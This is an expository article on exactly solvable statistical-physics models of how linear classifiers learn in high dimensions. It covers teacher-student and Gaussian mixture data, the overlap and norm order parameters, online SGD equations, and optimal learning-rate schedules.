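# Exactly solvable models of how classifiers learn in high dimensions

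## The two data models and the few numbers that describe a classifier

Exactly solvable models of learning are artificial classification problems for which a researcher can calculate a trained classifier's error instead of measuring it. The researcher chooses a probability distribution for the data and a training method, then derives the error on new examples from a few quantities, such as the number of training examples and the amount of noise. The subject developed in statistical physics in the late 1980s. Its basic object is the perceptron, a one-layer network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. In *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, Engel and Van den Broeck call it the "hydrogen atom" of the field, after the atom that physicists can solve completely.

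An exact answer requires an assumption about where the data come from. Classical statistical learning theory avoids that assumption and bounds the error for the worst possible data, but Mignacco (2022), in *Statistical physics insights on the dynamics and generalisation of artificial neural networks*, notes that such bounds are often far too pessimistic about networks in practice. A solvable model instead gives the typical error for one kind of data. The calculation becomes exact when the inputs have very many coordinates and the training set is correspondingly large. Real data often come close to this. A large image, for example, can have a million coordinates.

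### Training a linear classifier

A linear classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and returns one of two labels, +1 or −1. It has one weight per coordinate, and its output is the sign of a weighted sum:

ŷ = sign(w·x/√d), with w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d.

Dividing by √d keeps the sum at a moderate size when d is large and doesn't change any label. The inputs with w·x = 0 form a hyperplane through the origin, perpendicular to w, and the label depends on which side of it the input lies.

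To train the classifier one needs n labelled examples and a measure of how badly the current weights fit them. Write h for the output w·x/√d before taking the sign. The product yh is positive when the classifier labels the example correctly and negative when it errs. The training loss adds up some decreasing function ℓ of this product over the training set:

L(w) = Σ ℓ(y_μ w·x_μ/√d) + (λ/2)|w|², where μ runs from 1 to n.

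A common choice is the logistic loss, ℓ(v) = ln(1 + e^(−v)), which is close to zero when the output is confidently correct and grows almost linearly as the output becomes more confidently wrong. Minimizing the number of mistakes directly is difficult because a small change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged, so it doesn't show which way to move them. The last term is the ridge penalty, which penalizes long weight vectors with a strength set by λ.

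Gradient descent lowers the loss L in small steps. Each step computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which L rises fastest, and moves the weights in the opposite direction, replacing w with w − η∇L, where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the sum over only a random part of the training set, called the mini-batch. The batch fraction b is the share of the examples used in each step, and b = 1 gives full-batch gradient descent.

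The quantity of interest is the generalisation error, the probability that the trained classifier mislabels a new example from the same distribution. It can be much larger than the training error, the fraction of training examples the classifier mislabels. In *Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification*, Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) found settings in which a classifier trained with SGD labels every training example correctly while its generalisation error stays well above zero.

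### Two ways to generate labelled data

In the teacher-student model the labels come from a second linear classifier, the teacher, with fixed weights w* that the training method never sees. Each coordinate of an input is an independent standard normal number, and the label is the sign of the teacher's output:

y = sign(w*·x/√d), with |w*|² = d.

The classifier being trained is called the student. The teacher's hyperplane always fits the training set perfectly. Engel and Van den Broeck give a small example of such a task, in which the input is a pair of ten-digit binary numbers (d = 20) and the label indicates which number is larger. A perceptron can represent this rule exactly. There are about a million possible inputs, yet in their simulations the student's error is already small after a few hundred examples. That is many examples relative to the input dimension but very few relative to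 the number of possible inputs, which is why the amount of data is measured by the sample ratio α = n/d, the number of examples per input dimension.

The second model draws each input from one of two clusters, and the cluster determines the label:

x = y v*/√d + √Δ z, with |v*|² = d.

Here y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, z is a vector of independent standard normal variables, and Δ is the noise variance per coordinate. The cluster centres lie at v*/√d and −v*/√d, each at distance 1 from the origin. The noise vector is far longer, about 22 for Δ = 0.5 and d = 1,000, but most of that length lies in directions unrelated to the label. Along the line joining the two centres, the noise has a standard deviation of only √Δ, about 0.71, so a classifier that has found this line can label most inputs correctly.

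The two clusters still overlap. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture*, stress that in this regime even a classifier that knows the true centres misclassifies a finite fraction of the points. The teacher-student model as defined here has no such minimum error. In the mixture model, unlabelled data also carry some information about the centres, because the inputs have a larger variance along v* (1 + Δ instead of Δ). Unlabelled data carry no information about the teacher in the teacher-student model, since the inputs have the same distribution in every direction whatever the teacher is.

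Neither model closely resembles real data such as images or text. Part of the case for the mixture is indirect. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) cites evidence that the features a deep network computes for its last layer collapse into well-separated clusters, and that the layer then acts as a linear classifier on them. How far results for Gaussian data carry over to other data is the question of universality, which needs separate evidence.

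### Why a few averages suffice

A classifier with d = 1,000 has a thousand weights, and nobody wants an equation for each. Two averages over the weights turn out to determine the generalisation error:

m = w·w*/d for teacher-student data, or w·v*/d for the mixture;

q = |w|²/d.

The overlap m measures how far the weights point towards the teacher or the cluster centre, and the squared norm q measures how long they are. Physicists call such quantities order parameters, and statisticians call them summary statistics (Loureiro, 2024, *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning*). *A primer on analytical learning dynamics of nonlinear neural networks* (ICLR Blogposts) describes choosing a set that suffices as a design decision that is not always obvious. The choice is fairly easy for a linear classifier on these two data models, as the error formulas below show.

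Describing a classifier by m and q is useful only if they take predictable values. They do in the high-dimensional limit, where d and n go to infinity while α = n/d stays fixed. For example, before training, each weight is an independent normal random variable with mean 0 and variance R, so q is the average of d independent squares. Its mean is R and its standard deviation is R√(2/d), which shrinks as d grows because the random deviations of the separate terms largely cancel. The standard deviation is about 6% of R at d = 500 and 0.14% at d = 1,000,000. In the limit q equals R exactly, although each weight is still just as random.

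After training, the weights all depend on the same examples, so they are no longer independent and the textbook law of large numbers does not guarantee that their averages concentrate. Averages of dependent variables can still concentrate. For a model of a magnet in which each of d two-valued variables interacts with every other, Loureiro shows that the probability of an atypical average falls exponentially with d. (At low temperature the magnet has two typical values, equal and opposite.) Physicists call this property self-averaging, and it needs a separate proof for trained classifiers. In practice, d does not seem to have to be very large for the limit to be accurate. In *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues compared the predicted error of trained students with simulations at d = 1,000, averaged over 20 runs. The two agreed so closely that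 the researchers left out the error bars.

Keeping α fixed also preserves the effects of having limited data. If n grew much faster than d, the training set would determine the hidden vector completely, and if n grew much more slowly, the student would do little better than guess.

### From overlap to error

Consider teacher-student data first. A new input x gives two numbers, the teacher's output u = w*·x/√d and the student's output h = w·x/√d, and the student errs when their signs differ. Only the part of x that lies in the plane of w and w* affects either number. Because x is Gaussian with no preferred direction, this part points in a uniformly random direction within the plane. The teacher's boundary and the student's boundary are two lines in that plane, crossing at the angle θ between w and w*. They disagree inside two opposite wedges of angle θ each, which make up 2θ out of the full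 2π. The error is therefore θ/π. The cosine of θ is w·w*/(|w||w*|), which equals m/√q, so

generalisation error = arccos(m/√q)/π.

This formula gives ½ for a student with no overlap with the teacher and 0 for one perfectly aligned with it. Aubin and colleagues state it for a teacher of any length, with √(ρq) replacing √q when |w*|²/d equals ρ instead of 1.

For the mixture, multiply the output on a new input by its true label:

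y w·x/√d = w·v*/d + √Δ y w·z/√d = m + √(Δq) ζ.

The variable ζ is standard normal, because w·z is a sum of independent normal numbers and a random sign changes nothing about its distribution. The classifier errs when the whole expression is negative, that is when ζ falls below −m/√(Δq). The probability of this is the tail of the normal distribution, which one can write with the complementary error function erfc:

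generalisation error = ½ erfc(m/√(2Δq)).

In both formulas m and q enter only through the ratio m/√q, which is the cosine of the angle between w and the hidden vector. The final labels and the error therefore depend on the direction of the weights but not their length. Length does affect training, because the logistic loss depends on the size of yh as well as its sign. Two students whose weights have the same direction but different lengths will generally change differently at the next step, so a theory of training has to track q as well as the ratio.

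Both derivations also assume that the new input is independent of w. This holds for any fresh example, however the weights were learned, but fails for examples the student trained on, so m and q alone do not determine the training error.

### A worked example

Set Δ = 0.5 and α = 2, so there are two training examples per input dimension.

The oracle uses the true centre as its weight vector, w = v*. Then m = q = 1 and the error is ½ erfc(1), about 0.079. No classifier can do better on this mixture, however much data it has, because the remaining mistakes are inputs that noise has moved across the midline between the clusters.

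A classifier without access to v* has to estimate it. Since y² = 1, multiplying an input by its label gives y x = v*/√d + √Δ y z, which is the centre plus noise, whichever cluster the input came from. The obvious estimate averages these products over the training set:

w = (√d/n) Σ y_μ x_μ = v* + √(Δ/α) g,

where g is again a vector of independent standard normal numbers. This is the averaging classifier, and it is a form of Hebb's rule from early neural network theory. The noise g has no systematic component along v*, so in the high-dimensional limit m = 1. It does make the vector longer: q = 1 + Δ/α = 1.25. The error is ½ erfc(1/√1.25), about 0.103. In terms of direction, the cosine is 0.894 and the weights point about 27° away from the true centre.

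The overlap of the clusters accounts for 0.079 of the 0.103 error, and the limited training set accounts for the remaining 0.024. The error would be 0.159 with α = 0.5 and 0.084 with α = 10.

The independence assumption matters when computing the same classifier's training error, because each training example is itself one term of the average. That term adds |x_μ|²/n to the product of output and label, and this contribution tends to Δ/α = 0.25. The product's mean rises from 1 to 1.25 while its spread stays the same, so the product is negative, and the example misclassified, with probability 0.057. The averaging classifier is expected to make fewer mistakes than the oracle on its own training set, but more on new data.

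### Why averaging is optimal for the mixture

The Bayes-optimal error is the lowest average error that any method can reach from the training set when it is given the form of the data distribution and the value of Δ, but not the centre. For two balanced clusters, the averaging classifier attains this error, even though the rule looks crude.

The products y_μ x_μ are n noisy measurements of a single vector. With Gaussian noise, their average contains all the information they hold about that vector. Mignacco uses a prior in which the coordinates of v* are independent standard normal variables, which favours no direction. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution for v* given the data that is Gaussian, equally wide in all directions, and centred on α/(α + Δ) times the averaging vector (0.8 times in the example).

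A new input from the +1 cluster should lie near this estimated centre, and one from the −1 cluster near its mirror image. The clusters are equally common, and the uncertainty is the same around both points and in every direction, so the more probable label is that of the nearer point. The boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the two points, perpendicular to the averaging vector. The factor 0.8 shortens this vector but doesn't change its direction, so it doesn't affect the labels.

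Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, proved the corresponding result for a centre drawn uniformly from a sphere. Their limiting error for fully labelled data agrees with the formula above once we convert their σ² to Δ.

Plain averaging can fall short of the optimal error without these conditions. If the fraction ρ of inputs in the +1 cluster is not one half, the boundary has to move towards the rarer cluster. Mignacco shows that the averaging vector still reaches the Bayes-optimal error if one adds a constant (q/m)(Δ/2) ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) to the output. If we knew that most coordinates of v* were zero, the prior would no longer be isotropic, and a method that discarded small coordinates could do better than plain averaging.

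The result also does not carry over to the teacher-student model. There, the averaging rule gives m = √(2/π) and q = 2/π + 1/α, and its error at α = 100 is about 0.040. Aubin and colleagues find that the Bayes-optimal error falls as 0.4417/α for large α, which gives about 0.0044 at α = 100, about a ninth of the averaging rule's error. Averaging gives every example the same weight, including the many that lie far from the teacher's boundary and carry little information about its position.

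### What a theory of the final classifier leaves out

The teacher-student model began as a variation on a storage problem. In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated how many random input-label pairs a perceptron can fit. Random labels follow no rule, so there is nothing to generalise. According to Mignacco's account, *Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks* (Gardner and Derrida, 1989) introduced the version in which a teacher supplies the labels, under the name "model B". *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) then developed a general framework that also covers rules the student cannot represent exactly.

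Seung and colleagues take a static approach, as does most work that followed. They assume a random training process that settles into a Gibbs distribution, in which the probability of a weight vector falls exponentially with its training loss divided by a temperature. As the temperature goes to zero, only the vectors with the lowest loss remain. One can then compute m and q for these vectors without tracking how training reached them. With a convex loss and a positive ridge penalty there is exactly one such vector, so the static calculation is enough to describe the end point of gradient descent.

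A static theory gives only the final test error and misses the better classifiers that training passes through, as the worked example shows. In that example, full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss starts from w = 0, with no ridge penalty. At zero weights the loss has the same slope on every example, ℓ′(0) = −½, so the first step moves the weights to (η/2) Σ y_μ x_μ/√d. This is a multiple of the averaging vector, so the student reaches the Bayes-optimal error of 0.103 after a single step. The test error can't fall any further, and in the calculations of Mignacco and colleagues at Δ = 0.5 and α = 2 it rises steadily after that step. Runs that start from larger random weights have a higher minimum error but end at the same final value, that of the max-margin classifier.

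Mini-batches add a second difficulty. Huang and Deng (2027), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that the noise in SGD differs between directions and depends on the current weights and the data, so the process need not settle into any Gibbs distribution. Mignacco and colleagues write that static methods cannot give the performance of SGD with a finite batch even for the two-cluster mixture, where the loss is convex. To explain such effects, one has to follow m and q over time. When each example is used only once in training, a pair of ordinary differential equations is enough to do this.

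## Training on each example once

In online learning, every update uses a new example and then discards it. The weights depend only on earlier examples, so they are independent of the next one, and this keeps the derivation short.

### From one update to two equations

Take teacher-student data, with u and h again the teacher's and the student's outputs on a new input. The gradient of the loss on a single example always points along x, so one update has the form

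w → w + (η/√d) f x,

where f is a number that depends on the loss. The squared loss ½(y − h)² gives f = y − h, and a loss of the form ℓ(yh) gives f = −yℓ′(yh).

Taking the inner product with w* and dividing by d gives the change in the overlap. Squaring the new weight vector and dividing by d gives the change in the squared norm:

m → m + (η/d) f u,

q → q + (2η/d) f h + (η²/d) f² (|x|²/d).

Both lines are exact for any d. The factor |x|²/d tends to 1 in the high-dimensional limit and drops out.

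A single update changes m and q by an amount of order 1/d, so it takes about d examples to change either of them noticeably. It is therefore natural to measure time by t, the number of examples used so far divided by d. Since no example appears twice, t is also the sample ratio α of the data used so far.

Now consider a short interval of length δt. It contains d·δt updates, during which m and q barely move, so the total change is close to the number of updates times the average change. For fixed weights, u and h are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and

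E[u²] = 1, E[uh] = m, E[h²] = q.

The number f depends only on u and h, because the label is the sign of u. All the averages we need are therefore functions of m and q, and the individual weights disappear from the problem:

dm/dt = η E[fu],

dq/dt = 2η E[fh] + η² E[f²].

The random part of the changes is negligible when d is large. Each update changes m by its average amount plus a random deviation of order 1/d, which has mean zero whatever happened before. Over d updates, the average parts add up to a change of order 1, while the deviations largely cancel and leave a remainder of order √d × 1/d = 1/√d. This remainder is roughly 0.03 for d = 1,000 and goes to zero as d grows.

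Mace and Coolen, in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons*, first use a shortcut much like this one, but call one of its assumptions "not entirely satisfactory". They then derive an equation for the full probability distribution of m and q, find that its diffusion terms are of order 1/d, and recover the same result. Their simulations with 1,000 inputs follow the theory closely. Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026) use the same two variables in *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, and their single run at d = 1,000 also follows the theory closely. Mathematicians have proved convergence for a wide class of such models.

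### Where the η² term comes from

Loureiro (2022), in *Notes on one-pass SGD for ACDL 2022*, splits an online update into a step down the gradient of the loss averaged over the whole data distribution and a random error with mean zero. The error arises because the update uses one example instead of the whole distribution.

The random part of an update is much longer than the average part. The average vector E[fx] has a length of order 1, while fx has a length of about |f|√d. With d = 1,000, nearly all the squared length of an update comes from the random part. Training still works because the average part keeps pointing the same way, while the random part points in a new random direction each time.

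Such a random direction is almost perpendicular to both w and w*. The errors therefore cancel out in m, but they lengthen the weight vector, since the squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add. Each update adds about η²f²/d to q, so d updates add η²E[f²], which is the last term in the equation for q. The square of the averaged step adds only a term of order 1/d² per update, which disappears in the limit, so the η² term comes entirely from noise. It raises q without raising m, which lowers the cosine m/√q and increases the classifier's error.

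Mace and Coolen confirm this by deriving the equations for a student that follows the averaged gradient on an unlimited training set. These equations differ from the online equations only in lacking the η² term.

The noise term is also missing from the classical theory of SGD. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025) explain in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* that this theory keeps the dimension fixed and lets the step size go to zero, so SGD follows the gradient of the expected loss without noise. When the number of examples is only proportional to d, the steps can't be arbitrarily small, because the student would use up its data before its weights had changed much. Loureiro likewise notes that a learning rate that shrinks as d grows removes the noise term, but the student then needs more examples to make the same progress.

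Averaging the gradient over B new examples per update doesn't avoid this drawback. When time is measured in updates, the η² term becomes η²E[f²]/B. But each update also uses B times as much data, and when time is measured in examples, the equations are identical to those for single-example updates with learning rate η/B.

### A worked example: squared loss on sign labels

Suppose the teacher's labels are noiseless, y = sign(u), and a linear student learns them with the squared loss ½(y − h)², so that f = y − h.

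The equations need three averages. Let c = E[|u|] = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. Then E[yu] = c, because multiplying u by its sign gives |u|. For a given u the mean of h is mu, which gives E[yh] = cm. Finally, y² = 1. Inserting these gives

dm/dt = η(c − m),

dq/dt = 2η(cm − q) + η²(1 − 2cm + q).

The first equation doesn't involve q, and its solution for a student that starts from zero weights is

m(t) = c(1 − e^(−ηt)).

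The overlap tends to c whatever the learning rate. Setting m = c and dq/dt = 0 gives the final squared norm:

q = c² + η(1 − c²)/(2 − η).

Without the second term, m/√q would be 1 and the error would be zero. The student would then have the weights w = cw*, which minimise the expected squared loss and point exactly along the teacher. The second term keeps the student from reaching these weights. At η = 1 it makes q = 1, so the cosine m/√q is 0.798 and the error is arccos(0.798)/π ≈ 0.21. At η = 0.2, q is about 0.677 and the error is about 0.08.

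The student can represent the teacher's rule, the labels contain no mistakes, and the supply of examples is unlimited. The error persists only because the learning rate stays fixed. Solving for q at all times gives the whole learning curve from zero weights:

| Time t (examples per input dimension) | Error at η = 1 | Error at η = 0.2 | Error at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.281 | 0.278 | 0.283 |
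| 5 | 0.207 | 0.136 | 0.153 |
| 20 | 0.206 | 0.080 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 0.206 | 0.079 | 0.039 |
| Limit | 0.206 | 0.079 | 0.038 |

In the first row, a learning rate of 0.05 is not much slower than a learning rate of 1. While the weights are small, h is small too and f is nearly equal to y, so the student adds up labelled inputs, as the averaging classifier does. The learning rate then multiplies all the weights by the same factor and doesn't affect their direction. The rate does matter for a student that starts from large random weights, because their effect takes a time of order 1/η to fade. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025) describes the usual compromise, in which a small rate limits noise but slows convergence and a large rate does the opposite. Practitioners often vary the rate during training for this reason.

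The noise persists as the student improves because f doesn't go to zero. Even at the best weights, the student outputs cu where the label is +1 or −1, and the mean squared mismatch is 1 − c² ≈ 0.363. If the label were u itself instead of its sign, f would be u − h. Both f and the noise would then vanish when the student matched the teacher, and the error would go to zero at any fixed η below 2. *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning for Ensemble Teachers* covers linear teachers of this kind with random errors in their outputs, and the variance of these errors enters only through the η² term. With sign labels, the mismatch of 0.363 has the same effect as that variance, although nothing about the labels is random.

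For small η the final error is about 0.17√η, so halving the error requires a learning rate four times smaller. The square root appears because the error is proportional to the angle between student and teacher, which scales as √(q − c²), and q − c² is proportional to η.

### When training diverges

The full solution for the squared norm q contains a term proportional to e^(−η(2 − η)t), which decays for η between 0 and 2 and grows without bound for η above 2. At η = 2, q grows linearly. When η is 2 or more, the overlap still tends to c, but the vector keeps getting longer, so the cosine goes to zero and the error goes to ½, the error of random guessing.

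The value 2 comes from how an update changes the student's output on the example it has just used. Because |x|²/d is 1, the output goes from h to h + η(y − h). At η = 1 the new output equals the label. At η = 2 the error keeps its size but changes sign, and at any larger η the error grows. This happens on every example, each time in a new direction.

If the input coordinates have variance Δ instead of 1, the factor |x|²/d becomes Δ and the limit becomes 2/Δ. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi (2025) find in *Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent* that when the variances differ across directions, the threshold for squared loss depends on their average.

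This limit comes entirely from the noise. Without the η² term, q would converge for every positive η in these equations.

### Two clusters with logistic loss

For the Gaussian mixture, the derivation changes in two places. The input now has a component along the centre v*, and |x|²/d tends to Δ. With logistic loss, f = y s(yh), where

s(v) = 1/(1 + e^v).

The quantity s is the probability that the student, treated as a logistic model, assigns to the wrong label. An example that the student already classifies confidently and correctly has s near 0 and hardly changes the weights.

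The product yh is normal with mean m and variance Δq, the same distribution that determines the test error. Define two averages over it:

A = E[s(yh)], C = E[s(yh)²].

The equations are then

dm/dt = η[A − Δm(A − C)],

dq/dt = 2η[mA − Δq(A − C)] + η²ΔC.

The first term in each bracket comes from the cluster centre, and the second comes from the noise around it. The noise terms contain averages of s times a Gaussian variable, and integration by parts turns these into averages of the slope of s. Since s′ = −s(1 − s), the average slope is −(A − C), so no third average is needed.

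A and C have no closed formula, so one must compute them numerically. Each is an integral over a single normal variable, and a computer can evaluate both at every time step in negligible time for any d. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi give equations for many classes with different covariances, where the corresponding averages involve the first and second derivatives of the loss. Their equations reduce to the pair above for two opposite clusters with the same round noise.

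The beginning and end of training can be worked out without numerical integration. At zero weights, s = ½ for every example, so A = ½ and C = ¼. As long as the weights stay small, the solution is m = ηt/2 and q = η²(t² + Δt)/4. This gives q/m² = 1 + Δ/t, the same ratio as for the averaging classifier with α = t. A student with a small learning rate therefore starts Bayes-optimal, even though it sees each example only once, and stays close to optimal until its weights are large enough for s to differ much between examples.

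At the end of training with small η, the overlap settles near 2/Δ, and q exceeds m² by about η/2. With Δ = 0.5 and η = 1, the final error is about 0.082, compared with an oracle error of 0.079. The learning rate raises the final error much less here than in the sign-label example because, near the best direction, a small change of angle raises the mixture error in proportion to the square of the angle. The excess error is therefore proportional to η instead of √η.

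### How fast the classical rules learn

In the 1990s, physicists applied equations like these to learning rules that were already well known. Mace and Coolen trace the approach to a 1990 paper by Wolfgang Kinzel and Pál Ruján, which contains an early form of the pair of equations. David Saad and Sara Solla extended the approach to two-layer networks in 1995.

The classical rules differ only in f. Hebb's rule, the online form of the averaging classifier, uses f = y. The perceptron rule makes the same correction, but only when the student misclassifies the example. The AdaTron rule, from 1989, also corrects only mistakes, but multiplies the correction by |h|, so more confident mistakes cause larger changes. The table compares these rules at constant η on noiseless teacher-student data, using Mace and Coolen's results for the first three. The last column gives values from the long-time formula.

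| Rule | Correction f | Error at large t | At t = 100, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebb | y | 1/√(2πt) | 0.040 |
| Perceptron | y after a mistake, otherwise 0 | 0.278/t^(1/3) | 0.060 |
| AdaTron | y times the size of h after a mistake, otherwise 0 | 3/(η(3 − η)t), for η below 3 | 0.015 |
| Squared loss | y − h | does not decay | 0.206 |

The perceptron rule, which concentrates on mistakes, does worse than Hebb's rule, which ignores the student's answers. Mace and Coolen call this somewhat surprising. The η² term explains it, because the effect of noise on the direction of the weights depends on the size of the noise relative to their length. Under Hebb's rule, the length grows in proportion to t, so steps of constant size change the direction less and less. Under the perceptron rule, it grows only as t^(1/3), because updates become rare and each correction works against the student's current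 output.

Noise slows learning for the perceptron and Hebb rules. When Mace and Coolen remove it by dropping the η² term, the perceptron's error falls exponentially with time, and Hebb's falls as 1/t. The AdaTron's error falls as 1/t with or without the noise. Its corrections shrink automatically as the student improves, since the remaining mistakes lie close to the boundary, where |h| is small.

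The same effect appears in their simulations of students that start almost correct, with an error of about 0.025 and a weight vector of length 1. The error first rises under the Hebb and perceptron rules, because steps of fixed size easily turn a short vector away from the right direction. The AdaTron rule avoids this by scaling its steps with the length of the vector.

The error cannot decay faster than 1/t, because no method can achieve a lower error than the Bayes-optimal one, which is about 0.44/α. Mace and Coolen calculate that the best online rule reaches 0.883/t. Learning in a single pass with this rule therefore takes about twice as many examples as Bayes-optimal learning to reach the same error. The perceptron rule also reaches a 1/t decay if its learning rate falls at a suitable rate.

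The ranking depends on the teacher being a linear classifier. *A Simple Perceptron that Learns Non-Monotonic Rules* compares the same three rules on a teacher whose label is not a monotonic function of u, so no linear student can reproduce it. The AdaTron rule then loses its advantage, and in one case it becomes the worst of the three. This is probably because the student cannot avoid some confident mistakes on such a task, and the AdaTron rule makes its largest corrections in response to them.

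### No training error to compare with

Each new example is independent of what the student has learned so far, which makes the equations simple but also means they cannot describe overfitting. Because the student has never seen the example before, the probability that it misclassifies the example is exactly the generalisation error. Averaging the student's mistakes on incoming examples, each counted before the update, therefore measures the generalisation error, and there is no separate training error that could fall while the generalisation error rises.

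In online learning, a longer run always uses more examples, so we cannot use the equations to determine whether a student with a fixed training set should stop early. A constant learning rate leaves some error that a smaller learning rate reduces but more data does not, so this error is not overfitting, although it may look like it.

Reusing examples breaks the derivation because u and h are no longer jointly Gaussian. Coolen and Saad point out that once the number of updates is comparable to the size of the training set, examples begin to reappear and the weights become correlated with them. They simulated a perceptron with 10,000 inputs and 5,000 training examples. At t = 50, when each example had been used about a hundred times, the joint distribution of student and teacher outputs on the training set was clearly not Gaussian under either the Hebb or the AdaTron rule.

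In this setting, m and q still change predictably, but their current values no longer determine their rates of change. According to Mace and Coolen, no finite set of such averages obeys closed equations when the number of training examples is a fixed multiple of d.

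## Choosing learning rates and examples by optimal control

The online equations still hold if the learning rate changes during training, or if a rule determines which new examples the student uses. Researchers can therefore use them to search for the training schedule with the lowest final error, since testing a schedule only requires integrating a few equations.

### Training as a control problem

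Optimal control theory studies how to steer a system as it changes. Here the state s consists of the order parameters, usually m and q. The control a(t) is whatever the researcher can vary, such as the learning rate, and the online equations take the form ds/dt = F(s, a). The aim is to minimise the error ε at a fixed final time T, possibly within a budget, such as a limit on the number of labels.

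Standard control methods require far too much computation if the state consists of all d weights. In 1997, David Saad and Magnus Rattray avoided this problem by using the order parameters of a two-layer network as the state instead. Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco (2024), in *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning*, used the same approach to order tasks so that a network forgets as little as possible.

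An early decision affects the final error only through everything that happens afterwards, which makes its value hard to judge. Pontryagin's maximum principle, from the 1950s, handles this by adding a sensitivity for each state variable. The sensitivity p_m(t) is the change in the final error per unit change in m at time t, if the later controls stay the same. The sensitivity p_q(t) is the equivalent for q. At time T, the sensitivities are simply the derivatives of the error formula, and one finds the earlier values by working backwards:

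ds/dt = F(s, a), forwards from the known s(0),

−dp/dt = (∂F/∂s)ᵀ p, backwards from p(T) = ∂ε/∂s.

At every moment, the best control minimises p·F(s, a), the rate at which the current motion of the state changes the final error.

The two equations depend on each other through the control, so Mignacco and Mori solve them iteratively. They guess a schedule, integrate the state forwards and the sensitivities backwards, move the guess slightly towards the minimiser, and repeat. This usually takes a few hundred to a few thousand rounds. For some problems they instead divide training into short intervals and let a numerical optimiser choose the control in each. Either method can end at a schedule that is only locally optimal.

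### The best learning rate for noisy labels

The simplest case is a regression task. Student and teacher both output the weighted sum itself instead of its sign, and the labels are y = u + σξ, where ξ is standard normal. With the squared loss, f = y − h. The error is the mean squared difference between the two outputs on a new input:

e = E[(u − h)²] = 1 − 2m + q.

The averages in the online equations are E[fu] = 1 − m, E[fh] = m − q and E[f²] = e + σ². Combining the equations for m and q gives an equation for e alone:

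de/dt = −2ηe + η²(e + σ²) = −η(2 − η)e + η²σ².

At a constant learning rate below 2, the error settles where the two terms cancel, at ησ²/(2 − η).

To find the best schedule, note that there is now only one state variable and one sensitivity p. It equals 1 at time T, and the backward equation only rescales it by positive factors, so p is always positive. Minimising p·de/dt is then the same as minimising de/dt, and the best rate is simply the one that lowers the error fastest at each moment. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives −2e + 2η(e + σ²) = 0, so

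η = e/(e + σ²).

With this rate, de/dt = −e²/(e + σ²). Integrating from an initial error e₀ gives

t = ln(e₀/e) + σ²(1/e − 1/e₀).

The term σ²/e dominates at late times, so e ≈ σ²/t. The learning rate starts near 1 if the initial error is much larger than the noise, and later falls as 1/t.

The table shows the error for σ² = 0.25 and a student that starts from zero weights, so that e₀ = 1.

| Time t | Best schedule | η = 0.5 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
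|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.481 | 0.516 | 0.829 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.084 | 0.161 | 0.820 |
| 100 | 0.0027 | 0.083 | 0.013 | 0.138 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.083 | 0.013 | 0.0013 |

A fairer comparison allows a different constant rate for each run length. The best constant for t = 100 is about 0.037, which gives an error of 0.0054, twice that of the schedule. This ratio grows only logarithmically with run length. Other methods can improve little on the schedule. Ordinary least squares, which fits all the examples at once, has an error of σ²/(t − 1), nearly the same as the schedule's for large t.

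### When the fastest improvement is the wrong choice

The best schedule in this example doesn't depend on T, because a lower error now always means a lower error later. This is no longer true when the state has several variables.

In *The High Line*, Collins-Woodfin, Seroussi and colleagues (2024) compare two greedy rules for setting the learning rate in regression. The Polyak stepsize reduces the distance between student and teacher weights as fast as possible, and exact line search does the same for the error. Both give η = e/(e + σ²) when the inputs have unit variance in every direction. When the variances differ, line search can be arbitrarily slower than the best fixed rate, even without label noise. The remaining error eventually lies mostly in directions of small variance, where learning is slow. Larger steps would speed up learning there, but they would also add noise in the other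 directions and raise the error at first, so line search keeps the steps small.

Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, solve the full control problem for a linear model in which the variance of the k-th feature falls as k^(−β) and its contribution to the teacher's output falls as k^(−γ). The best schedule depends on the run length T, because noise from early steps mostly fades before the end and it is better to reduce noise late. If β is smaller than γ, the learning rate should decay gradually to zero from an initial value that is lower for longer runs. If β is larger, the rate should stay at the highest stable value for most of the run and fall only near the end. Practitioners already use both kinds of schedule.

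The gain is larger here than with equal directions. For γ = 3.5 and β = 5, the excess error falls as T^(−1/2) under the best schedule, compared with T^(−1/3) under the best constant rate. With β = 2, the exponents are −0.71 and −0.56.

Reducing the learning rate too early can also do lasting harm when the loss has many valleys. In *Optimal learning rate schedules in high-dimensional non-convex optimization problems*, D'Ascoli, Refinetti and Biroli (2022) trained a student with two hidden units. It got stuck at a high error if the rate fell before a certain crossover time, but starting a 1/t decay after that time brought the error to zero.

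### Curricula, dropout and input noise

A curriculum presents examples in order of difficulty. In Mignacco and Mori's model, each input has a relevant half, which determines the label through a linear teacher, and an irrelevant half. The irrelevant half is zero in easy examples and has variance 2 in hard ones. The student sees equal numbers of easy and hard examples up to T = 12. The control is the difficulty of the next example, and the state consists of the student's overlap with the teacher and the squared norms of its relevant and irrelevant weights.

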